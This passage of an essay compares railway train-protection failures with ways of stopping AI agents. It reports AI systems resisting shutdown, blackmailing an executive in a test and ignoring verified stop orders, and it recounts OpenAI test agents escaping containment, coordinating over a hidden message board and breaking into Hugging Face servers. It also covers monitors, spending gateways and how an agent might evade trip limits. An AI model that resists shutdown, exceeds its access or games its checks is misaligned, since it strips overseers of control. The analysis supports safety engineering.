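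TPWS would almost certainly have prevented the collision at Ladbroke Grove by braking the Turbo at signal SN109. A train braked from 40 mph stops in about 180 metres, and the Turbo travelled several hundred metres past the signal before it hit the express.

Southall was a harder case for TPWS. If a speed check 400 metres before a red signal had triggered the brakes on a train travelling at 200 km/h, the train would still have passed the signal at about 175 km/h. The Southall train was also running without working AWS, which shares cab equipment with TPWS. On many trains, isolating one system also disables the other, so an express fitted with TPWS might have had no protection from either if it had the same fault.

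### What the joint inquiry recommended

Uff and Cullen held a joint inquiry into train protection and reported in March 2001. They found weaknesses in TPWS but concluded that the railway should continue to install it, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*. TPWS was available immediately, and waiting for something better would have left the railway with only AWS in the meantime.

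They also recommended against significantly extending British Rail's ATP. According to Brightmine, this was because European law was about to require more modern systems on much of the network, so Railtrack would have had to buy the old equipment and then replace it.

Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that Uff and Cullen called for a law requiring full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h. In practice this meant the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard form of ATP.

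The railway did not meet that date. An industry team warned in 2002 that installing the system so quickly would reduce the number of trains the network could run, and that some passengers would switch to cars, which are much more dangerous per mile. The argument is serious, although it came from organizations that would have had to pay for the work. Most British main lines still do not have the European system, and TPWS, intended as a stopgap, is now the main protection on most of the network.

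Pam Warren, who survived Ladbroke Grove and has campaigned on rail safety since, later wrote a report on the industry's progress. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) replied that the inquiries after the crash had made 200 recommendations, 28 of them on train protection, and that the industry had closed or addressed them all. It argued that TPWS had reduced the risk so far that the European system was no longer reasonably practicable for train protection alone. The argument is sound if TPWS is as effective as the industry estimates from its models. It also means that TPWS, a temporary measure, worked well enough to remove the legal case for the permanent system.

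### Running with protection isolated

The rules on isolated equipment changed more quickly. For each kind of failure, operators now need a plan specifying where the train must come out of service. A driver whose AWS or TPWS fails during a journey must tell the signaller, and generally has to slow down unless a second competent person rides in the cab.

The reason for such rules can be shown with a simple formula. If protection is off for a fraction u of journeys, and fails with probability p when it is on, the chance that it will be missing when a driver makes a mistake is

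u + (1 − u)p

With u at 2 percent and p at 1 in 1,000, the result is 2.1 percent. Making the equipment ten times more reliable reduces this only to 2.01 percent, while halving the time it is off reduces it to 1.1 percent. For Great Western's ATP in 1997, u was so large that p hardly mattered.

The formula assumes that drivers are no more likely to make mistakes when the protection is off. An incident at Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire on 7 March 2015 showed why this can be wrong. A steam locomotive, *Tangmere*, was pulling a charter train towards a temporary speed restriction when its AWS gave a warning. The driver did not respond in time, so the brakes began to apply. The rules required the crew to let the train stop and then speak to the signaller. Instead, they isolated the AWS to stop the braking, and this also disabled TPWS.

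The driver then missed a caution signal and passed the next signal, SN45, at red. The train stopped on the junction, which an express had crossed less than a minute earlier. Nobody was hurt.

Investigators found that activity in the cab had distracted the driver, who may also have had a higher workload than normal. He may have misunderstood the AWS warning, partly because the speed restriction sign was in the wrong place. The same confusion could therefore have contributed both to the missed signal and to the isolation of the equipment, which left the driver without protection when he most needed it.

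Wootton Bassett also casts some doubt on the value of a second person in the cab, because *Tangmere*'s crew disabled the protection together. A colleague who shares the driver's task and wish to keep moving is not independent as a second sensor channel is. A court later fined the operating company £200,000, and the driver received a suspended prison sentence.

At Southall, the equipment developed a fault, which the organization then tolerated. Reliable equipment and prompt repairs address that problem. At Wootton Bassett, the crew disabled equipment that had worked correctly, which calls for an isolating switch that is hard to reach while the train is moving, or one that alerts the signaller as soon as somebody uses it.

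### Chatsworth and the American deadline

The United States had a similar argument about cost but decided differently. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the engineer driving the commuter train had been distracted by text messages. He sent the last one 22 seconds before the collision. The line had no equipment to stop a train that passed a red signal.

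The board had been calling for such equipment since at least 1990. Within five weeks of the Chatsworth crash, Congress passed and the president signed a law requiring Positive Train Control (PTC) on many main lines by the end of 2015.

Congress did this without a favourable cost-benefit result. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rules in 2010, it estimated that PTC would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. Britain had rejected ATP because of a ratio of about seven to one. Supporters of PTC replied that it would also bring commercial benefits, such as better use of track, but the agency considered these too uncertain to count in full.

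A legal deadline did not guarantee timely protection either. The railroads had trouble obtaining radio frequencies and making their systems work together, and in 2015 Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with a possible further extension to 2020. Meanwhile, trains continued to crash in ways that PTC was designed to prevent. In May 2015, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. In December 2017, another derailed at DuPont, Washington, on the first day of passenger service on a new route, killing three. PTC was being installed on that line but was not yet operating.

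DuPont resembles Southall in that no rule made the service wait for working protection. The operator at DuPont had started a fast service before the protection was ready. At both places the protective devices were out of use, because of delay or because their unavailability was tolerated, and none failed to act when triggered. At Ladbroke Grove and Chatsworth, the train or the line had no such device, largely because of cost.

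US rules now address the question that Railtrack's rules left open. If PTC fails during a journey, the train may generally continue at reduced speed, but only as far as the next place the railroad has designated for repairing or exchanging the equipment. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed changes to give railroads more flexibility during some outages.

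## What experiments and incidents show about stopping AI systems

At Southall, a train crashed while its protection was switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI disabled some safeguards while testing how well its models could hack. AI agents in the tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. An automatic monitor had alerted OpenAI's staff about two weeks earlier, but they decided not to stop the tests.

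Few incidents of this kind are public, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. Most of these experiments test whether a model stops when someone tells it to, but an instruction is only one way to stop an agent.

### Places to stop an agent

An AI model only produces output. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a request, and an ordinary program that holds the password to the email account carries it out. The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, concludes that a model's resistance to shutdown has no effect unless the program executes it. Whoever controls the program can revoke a password or cut a connection, whatever the model writes. Perez lists six places to intervene:

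| Where | What a stop there does | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| Credentials and connections to tools | Cuts access to an account or service | The program, through another tool or route | The company using the agent |
| The program's server | Ends the program | A new copy on another server | That company or a cloud operator |
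| The model's servers | Stop answering the program | The program, with actions already under way | The model's provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Anything running on other processors | A chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Shuts down the equipment | Effects on other systems, possibly with the logs lost | A utility or data centre |

None of these stops can recall a sent email or reverse a payment. A company that runs an agent on a rented server using another company's model can close the agent's accounts but cannot switch off the model. The model's provider can, but may not know what the agent is doing.

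### Experiments with shutdown scripts

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether 13 models would resist shutdown, running more than 100,000 trials. The models worked through a list of mathematics problems and ran a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Perez, some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 percent of runs.

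How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, o3 resisted in 2 percent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2 percent. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

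Thorstad, a philosopher, considers this weak evidence of dangerous resistance. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it, and continuing would harm nobody. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to delete and replace them, which does not fit a survival drive. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Palisade found more resistance when it told models they would never run again.

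Unclear instructions probably explain much of the resistance to shutdown. Relying on instructions to stop an agent is still risky, because shutting down Grok 4 worked in 28 or 98 percent of runs, depending on how the researchers phrased the request.

Rates of misbehaviour to avoid shutdown are lower in realistic settings. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, placed leading models in a fictional company that planned to shut them down, and five blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs. Perez contrasts this with a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios, where the rate of misbehaviour linked to avoiding shutdown was about 16 percent. The figures measure different behaviour, so their ratio means little. The blackmail study had also deliberately removed milder options. Chin writes that a change in training cut the rate in Anthropic's blackmail test from 65 to 19 percent, and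 that newer Claude models are at or near zero. Anthropic has since found other worrying behaviour in different tests.

### Real and false requests to stop

An agent that obeys every request to stop is also unsafe. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut itself down for a stranger posing as its owner.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for both errors. They cut off each of 150 recorded programming sessions at ten points and inserted a request to stop in six wordings, which made 63,000 tests across seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorized operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on sessions recorded from real developers.

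The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, again without the check, they planted 32 false stop requests per model in files and query results that the agent would read. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most failures:

| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a false request, no check |
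|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

In reactor terms, ignoring a real request is a failure on demand, and obeying a false one is a spurious trip. When models can't check who is asking, those that rarely make one of these errors tend to make the other often. The signature check made most models much less likely to ignore real requests, but the experiment with false requests does not show how much the check would reduce obedience to them.

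Models did not always obey a request after confirming it. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had learned that the signature was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. After receiving a budget warning that included an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". In 77 percent of the failures where there was no signature check, the agent carried on without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss most of these failures.

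An explicit refusal can be misleading too. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused a harmful request in words and later began to carry it out. The program running the model did not end the run after the refusal and kept prompting the model for a next step. These agents lacked latching, which should be added in the program.

The *ShutdownMod* figures have limits. In the benchmark tests, models responded to recorded histories, and no commands were run. The false requests all used the same wording. The scoring was also strict, since in 18.5 percent of the failures in developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone stopping.

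### Predicting a violation

A monitor that detects trouble early enough can stop an agent without the model's agreement. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied sequences in which each step looks harmless, as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary to an outsider. They recorded 357 runs of agents on 40 simulated tasks and assigned a risk level after each step, based on how sensitive the data was, how powerful the agent's tools were and whether anyone could undo its actions.

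They then estimated the chance of moving from each level to the next. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13 percent chance of committing a violation on its next step, a 13 percent chance of rising to "elevated" and a 74 percent chance of staying where it was. From "elevated", the chance of a violation was 7 percent per step. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

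Within five steps it is about 46 percent. The monitor calculates this separately for each type of task and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold.

On 72 runs reserved for testing, it flagged 36 of the 38 violations, or 94.7 percent, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. It raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs, or 11.8 percent. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 53 percent of the violations and raised false alarms on 38 percent of the safe runs. If each step takes five seconds, that average warning is less than 20 seconds, so a machine, rather than a person, would usually have to act on the alarm.

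A simple rule based on task type would have done about as well as the monitor. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 97 percent of the violations, with false alarms on 12 percent of the safe runs. The monitor's main contribution may therefore be to show when in a task the danger rises.

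The labels are also crude. The classifier could detect that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts first. Nearly all the runs used one model, Claude Sonnet, and the test measured predictions on recordings, without interrupting a live agent.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In May, agents meant to be isolated from one another began leaving messages in a shared software repository. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an internal team saw an agent using this message board about a month before the monitor's alert on 27 June, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced the alert to agents using the message board, and the on-call team decided that the evaluation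 could continue.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the repository and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026). But the message board was soon back, and agents then found another flaw and got out, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

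*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

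According to IT Brief Australia, Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an automated system that uses a language model to sort security signals. The company's security team stopped it with the help of AI agents, without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

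The agents at OpenAI continued after the stop at Hugging Face. Sabin reports that on 19 July they exploited a machine in their testing environment and then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test that day, another model gained access with a key that earlier agents had left behind.

OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company cannot prove this, but if it is right, the case resembles Southall. OpenAI also calls for security controls that are independent of one another. Sabin adds that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models were sometimes rewarded after using unintended methods when their proper tools failed.

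### Anthropic's test incidents and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A working network barrier would have contained the models whatever they concluded about their surroundings.

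In a different case, people stopped a public service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, citing a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

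Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether the stop was necessary. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter against the demonstrated method.

| Stop | What detected the problem | Who or what stopped it | How long it took | Who allowed a restart |
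|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clean-up, 4 July | An outage, after a monitor's alert that staff did not act on | OpenAI's staff | A week after the alert | Nobody. The message board came back without approval |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Automated monitoring at Hugging Face | Its security team, with AI agents | Several days | OpenAI set the conditions for its own later tests |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A demonstrated way around the safeguards | Anthropic, on the government's order | A reported 90 minutes from the order | The government eased its restrictions in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide after 19 days |

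The fastest stop happened when a single company controlled the models' servers and no agent was working against it. It was also the least selective, because it cut off every user of both models.

### What 1,213 incidents add

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Of 1,213 incidents in which AI was central, 972, or about 80 percent, involved no stop. Perez did not count it as a stop when a company withdrew a system after the harm was complete. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

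In 632 of the cases without a stop, Perez judged that one had been possible in principle but that either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. Which of these was missing depended on how independently the system acted:

| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Cases where the missing element was technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 18% | 71 of 538 (13%) |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 25 of 59 (42%) |
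| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 30 of 35 (86%) |

The last row provides little evidence about software agents, because Perez's definition of "agentic" includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Just two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that appeared to resist being stopped. The records end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

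Two language models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of cases, but since most incidents had no stop, they would have agreed on about 63 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.46

In 60 percent of cases, the two models gave the same answer on whether a stop had been feasible, with a kappa of only 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models' answers had matched, and changed the answer in 5. Two models can therefore make the same mistake, as the independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

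Judgements about autonomy were among the least reliable, and Perez has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. He also coded harm from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, which raises the legal share for non-agentic systems. People report harms more readily than quiet successes, so the database behind the 80 percent figure probably omits many systems that somebody stopped in time.

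## Whether the engineering lessons carry over to AI

Few of the stops in Perez's catalogue of AI incidents came from a technical cutoff inside the system, whereas reactors, grids and railways depend on such cutoffs. Automatic shutdowns work there because engineers can measure something closely tied to the harm and know a state in which the process can safely rest. The device that stops the process is outside it and acts before the damage is done, and the process does not change its behaviour to avoid being stopped. AI agents meet some of these conditions well and others badly, depending largely on how a company sets up the agent.

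### Something to measure

An ordinary program can count the payments an AI agent makes, the files it deletes and its connections to unfamiliar addresses, and these counts are more exact than a pressure sensor's readings. It can't count deceptions of a customer or secrets leaked in paraphrase the same way. To catch those, a monitor has to interpret text, and it makes far more mistakes than a reactor's pressure channel.

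Critics can fairly object that the quantities we can count are often the wrong ones to monitor, since an agent could ruin a company with a single email. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Reactor protection systems also detect danger indirectly, by measuring a few quantities that almost any serious accident would disturb. Similarly, many harmful plans require an AI agent to obtain money, a password or an outside connection. OpenAI's agents had to reach the internet before they could attack Hugging Face, and an automatic shutdown triggered by that connection would not have needed to identify their purpose. This defence is weaker for AI than for reactors, because physics limits how a reactor can fail, while an agent may find a route that nobody listed.

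### A state to stop in

Unlike a reactor, a model needs no cooling after it is shut down. The problem is the work it leaves unfinished, such as a database half moved to a new server. Stopping an agent that runs a continuous service also stops the service, much as tripping a power line cuts off the people who depend on it.

Designers cannot work out in advance a safe stopping point for every task a general-purpose agent might attempt, but they can limit the agent to actions that people can undo. Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. Transactions cannot recall emails already sent, and a continuous service needs a person or a simpler program to take over when the agent stops. Perez's proposed reforms include fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

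### An actuator out of the agent's reach

The company can keep its passwords in a separate program, often called a gateway. The agent requests a payment, and the gateway makes it or refuses. The agent and the gateway are then about as independent of each other as the US criteria require a reactor's control and protection systems to be.

The arrangement fails if the agent finds a way around the gateway. Agents that write and run their own code are good at finding one, and in 2026 several escaped test environments meant to contain them. Making the gateway the only route is an ordinary but hard problem in computer security. Solving it is realistic for an agent that buys office supplies but doubtful for one that looks for security flaws.

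### Enough time

An agent that takes a step every five seconds takes 12 a minute, too many for someone supervising several agents to read. A gateway can compare a payment with a fixed limit in milliseconds. It also has an advantage over a reactor trip, because it can check an action before the action takes effect.

Financial firms learned the value of such checks before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. If the losses grew steadily, an automatic loss limit of $10 million would have stopped trading after about one minute. US regulators already required brokers to check orders against preset limits, and they later penalized Knight for inadequate safeguards.

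Checks against fixed limits are fast enough for almost any agent. Checks that require judgement are slower, and a company may not accept the delay in work such as defending a network against an attack.

### A process that expects the trip

An AI agent may change its behavior to avoid an automatic shutdown, whereas the neutrons in a reactor behave the same way whether or not the reactor has one. For example, an agent may learn what size of payment triggers a shutdown and split a large payment into smaller ones to stay below that limit. It need not be hostile to do this. If training rewards finished tasks and a shutdown leaves the task unfinished, training also rewards whatever avoids the shutdown.

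A capable agent could also make several safeguards fail together, as the intruders behind Triton tried to do at a petrochemical plant. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), makes this point about the people who would order a shutdown, whom a capable system might deceive, coerce or feed false monitoring data.

The most serious break in the analogy is that an AI agent may anticipate what will trip its protections, but this weakens some protections more than others. A spending cap works even if the agent knows the exact limit, because the agent still cannot exceed it, whereas a monitor for suspicious behaviour becomes less effective once the agent knows which behaviour gets flagged. Engineers who expect an agent to anticipate its trips should therefore rely more on hard limits and less on detection.

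### AI controllers inside fixed limits

The engineering lessons carry over best when an AI system controls a physical machine that engineers can model. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues describe a neural network that controlled TCV, a fusion experiment in Switzerland. The network set the voltages on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to hold a hot plasma in a chosen shape. It was trained in a simulator, which ended any run that crossed an operating limit. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma before handing control to the network.

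A neural network trained to respect limits may still exceed them, so something outside it has to enforce them. Lui Sha described a general way to do this in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine as long as a simple, well-understood one could still bring it back to safety. The simple controller takes over just before recovery becomes impossible. The braking curve in automatic train protection marks this kind of boundary, and it works equally well whether the driver is a human or an AI.

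This works without anyone understanding the network, as long as someone knows where the boundary lies. That requires equations that describe the machine and a tested way to shut it down. Shutdown is difficult even in fusion, because a plasma that collapses suddenly can damage the vessel, so the safe response is often to reduce the current in stages. No such equations exist for an AI agent that negotiates contracts.

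### An agent that can spend and delete

Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies and computing time and delete old files. On a normal day it spends £3,000 and deletes 2,000 files. All its requests go through a gateway with these invented limits:

| Quantity measured | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A single payment | £500 | Hold that payment for approval and let other work continue |
| Payments in any hour | £1,500 | Trip |
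| Payments in any 24 hours | £6,000 | Trip |
| Files deleted in any 10 minutes | 500 | Trip |
| Attempts to delete a backup or alter the gateway | 1 | Trip |
| Silence from the logging system | 10 seconds | Trip |

The payments need both an hourly and a daily limit. An agent that spent £1,499 every hour would never reach the hourly limit, but would spend almost £36,000 in a day. The limits also have to apply to the company's whole account, because otherwise ten copies of the agent could spend ten times as much.

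If the gateway checks each payment before sending it, the company cannot lose more than £6,000 a day. If it instead reads the bank's records 30 seconds later, a faulty agent making five £100 payments a second will spend another £15,000 after crossing the limit. No setpoint, however low, would then keep the loss to £6,000.

For deletions, the gateway moves files to a store the agent cannot reach. A separate program erases them after 30 days, but a trip suspends the erasing too.

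After a trip, the gateway refuses every request, cancels the agent's passwords and saves the logs. The trip is latched, so the gateway still refuses requests an hour later, when the hourly total has fallen back to zero. The model may go on producing text, but the text has no effect.

Shutting down an agent will leave some tasks half done. Suppose it had sent a supplier £300 without receiving confirmation, and was moving 1,000 files, of which it had copied 600 and deleted 350 of the originals. An ordinary program cleans up without using the agent, since the agent may be what went wrong. The program checks with the bank whether the payment went through, because sending it again might pay the supplier twice. It then restores the 350 deleted originals. The duplicates take up some extra space, but no files are lost.

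Only a named person who is not responsible for the agent's deadlines may reset the trip, and that person must first record its cause. The reset makes the gateway ready again but does not restart the agent. A separate command restarts it with new passwords and an empty queue, so requests from before the trip cannot go through. The daily spending total carries over, because otherwise every reset would allow another £6,000.

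These limits would not stop the agent from paying £499 to a fraudulent supplier. They cap the damage, and people still have to check what the company bought.

### The price of a false stop

False stops cost money. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches every harmful task but also stops 1 percent of the harmless ones, so it makes about ten false stops a day and one justified stop every ten days. If each false stop costs £25 in staff time, the monitor pays for itself only if the average harm it prevents is more than £2,500. With the 11.8 percent false-alarm rate in the *SafetyDrift* experiment, the figure would be about £29,500.

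The effect on staff may be worse than the cost. At the 1 percent rate, only about 1 stop in 100 is justified, so staff will learn to reset the system without checking why it stopped, as reactor operators learned to end emergency injections. Managers with deadlines will ask for exemptions or higher limits. Equipment was the main expense in Britain's dispute over ATP, but software trips are cheap to install. Most of their cost comes from the interruptions, which a company can avoid at any time by switching the trips off.

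Competition adds to the pressure not to stop an AI system. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, as saying that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. A rule that applied to every company would remove some of the competitive disadvantage of using one. Companies can also reduce false stops by holding a single doubtful action, as the gateway does with large payments, instead of halting the whole agent.

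### Automatic stops from outside

People who favour automatic external stops argue that only a machine can act fast enough, and that a stop should not depend on the cooperation of the system it stops. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be made to stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Reactor relays use the same fail-safe principle, so the loss of a signal shuts the reactor down.

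The idea also has the drawbacks of fail-safe design. If one message in a million got lost, each chip would stop needlessly about once every two years, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips, one would stop every ten minutes. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would nearly eliminate these false stops if the losses were independent, but a real stop would then take up to three minutes. A fault at the sender would halt every chip at once, including those that hospitals rely on. An intruder who took over the sender could also halt them all deliberately.

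Automatic stops are easiest to justify when they are local and enforce a numerical limit, like the spending limits above. A single automatic shutdown for all AI would need a reliable measurement of danger, which nobody has, and triggering it by mistake would be extremely disruptive.

### Human authority to stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, credit or critical infrastructure, be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. It does not require an automatic trigger, so the decision to stop is left to people. Perez points out that such rules rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state.

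A person may have information that the equipment lacks, such as that an unusual payment is for an emergency repair. A person can also answer for the decision afterwards. Shutting down a service that thousands of people use is partly a choice about whose interests come first, and there are good reasons not to leave that choice to a threshold in a program.

People may fail to act even when the danger is obvious. Perez describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. For more than 20 minutes, passengers walked past without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Such cases are rare, and bystanders usually intervene in public conflicts. But a supervisor watching an AI agent has a harder task than those passengers, because the agent's harmful actions may look like ordinary work until the harm is done.

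Human authority is therefore a poor substitute for a fast automatic limit. It works well for handling problems the limits miss and for deciding whether to restart, when there is usually time to think.

### How interruptions change learning

A different approach is to build AI systems that accept being stopped, a disposition called corrigibility. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined one obstacle in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). If people interrupt a system while it is learning, it may learn to avoid the interruptions.

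Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Suppose sorting is worth 8 points and fetching 10. It rains half the time, and staff then stop the robot outdoors and carry it in, which leaves it with 2 points. Two standard learning methods draw different conclusions from this. Each updates its estimate of an action's value towards a target:

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

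Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and Q is the estimated value of taking an action in the next situation, s′. Sarsa uses a′, the action actually taken next, even if staff forced it, while Q-learning uses the best action available. With r at 0 and γ at 1, Sarsa values going outside at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points, so the robot stays indoors even on dry days. Q-learning values it at 10, so the robot still goes out.

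Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, provided the interruptions leave the system enough chances to explore. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible. The result applies to systems that are interrupted repeatedly during learning and resume after each interruption. It does not show that a system able to reason about its off switch would leave the switch alone.

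Language models also learn differently, partly from text about shutdown and partly from scores on their own attempts at tasks. The practical lesson probably still applies. A developer who interrupts an attempt during training and then scores it as a failure teaches the model that interruptions are bad.

### Systems that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) goes further and suggests making shutdown the system's main goal. Almost any other goal gives a capable system a reason to stay on, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. The system would instead try to shut itself down and, if it could not, would do useful work as its second choice.

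Developers would place the AI system inside two barriers. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to get through it, and a button just beyond it switches the system off. The outer barrier is as strong as possible. If developers fear that the system might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a web page that shuts it down on its first visit. If they fear manipulation, they can provide puzzles about how people think that open the inner barrier when solved. These puzzles must be easier than manipulating someone.

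Under this proposal, an AI system too weak to get past the inner barrier stays inside and works, while a dangerously capable one switches itself off. This resembles the inherent shutdown of a reactor whose chain reaction weakens as it heats up. The strength of the inner barrier acts as the setpoint, because it determines how capable a system must be before it shuts down.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous system. It rests on four assumptions:

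- Every dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a weaker set that is already enough to get through the inner barrier.
- Developers test a system in the range between the two before they build anything stronger.
- That system chooses to leave and press the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four hold, the valve acts before the danger arrives. For example, if 80 on a scale of persuasive skill is dangerous and 60 opens the inner barrier, developers get a warning when they go from a system at 50 to one at 70, but not when they jump from 50 to 90.

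The third assumption is hard to check. A reactor's feedback is a physical property that engineers can measure, but training only roughly determines what an AI system pursues. A model told earlier to finish every task might delay its shutdown until it has finished them. It might also choose a destructive way to shut down, or first create other systems to make sure it stays off.

The fourth depends on people. After a shutdown, a developer will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and try again, which amounts to raising a setpoint because the trip keeps acting. Conitzer also considers whether the system would waste its time trying to escape, and thinks developers could set it up to give up soon and do its work. A more troubling possibility is that people come to depend on a system that one day reaches the button and shuts down.

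Conitzer presents the valve as an addition to other safeguards, and its assumptions don't support a stronger claim. Willingness to stop helps because it removes the agent's reason to defeat its trips. But it cannot replace the trips, because the same training flaw could make a system both dangerous and unwilling to stop.

### Laws and proposals

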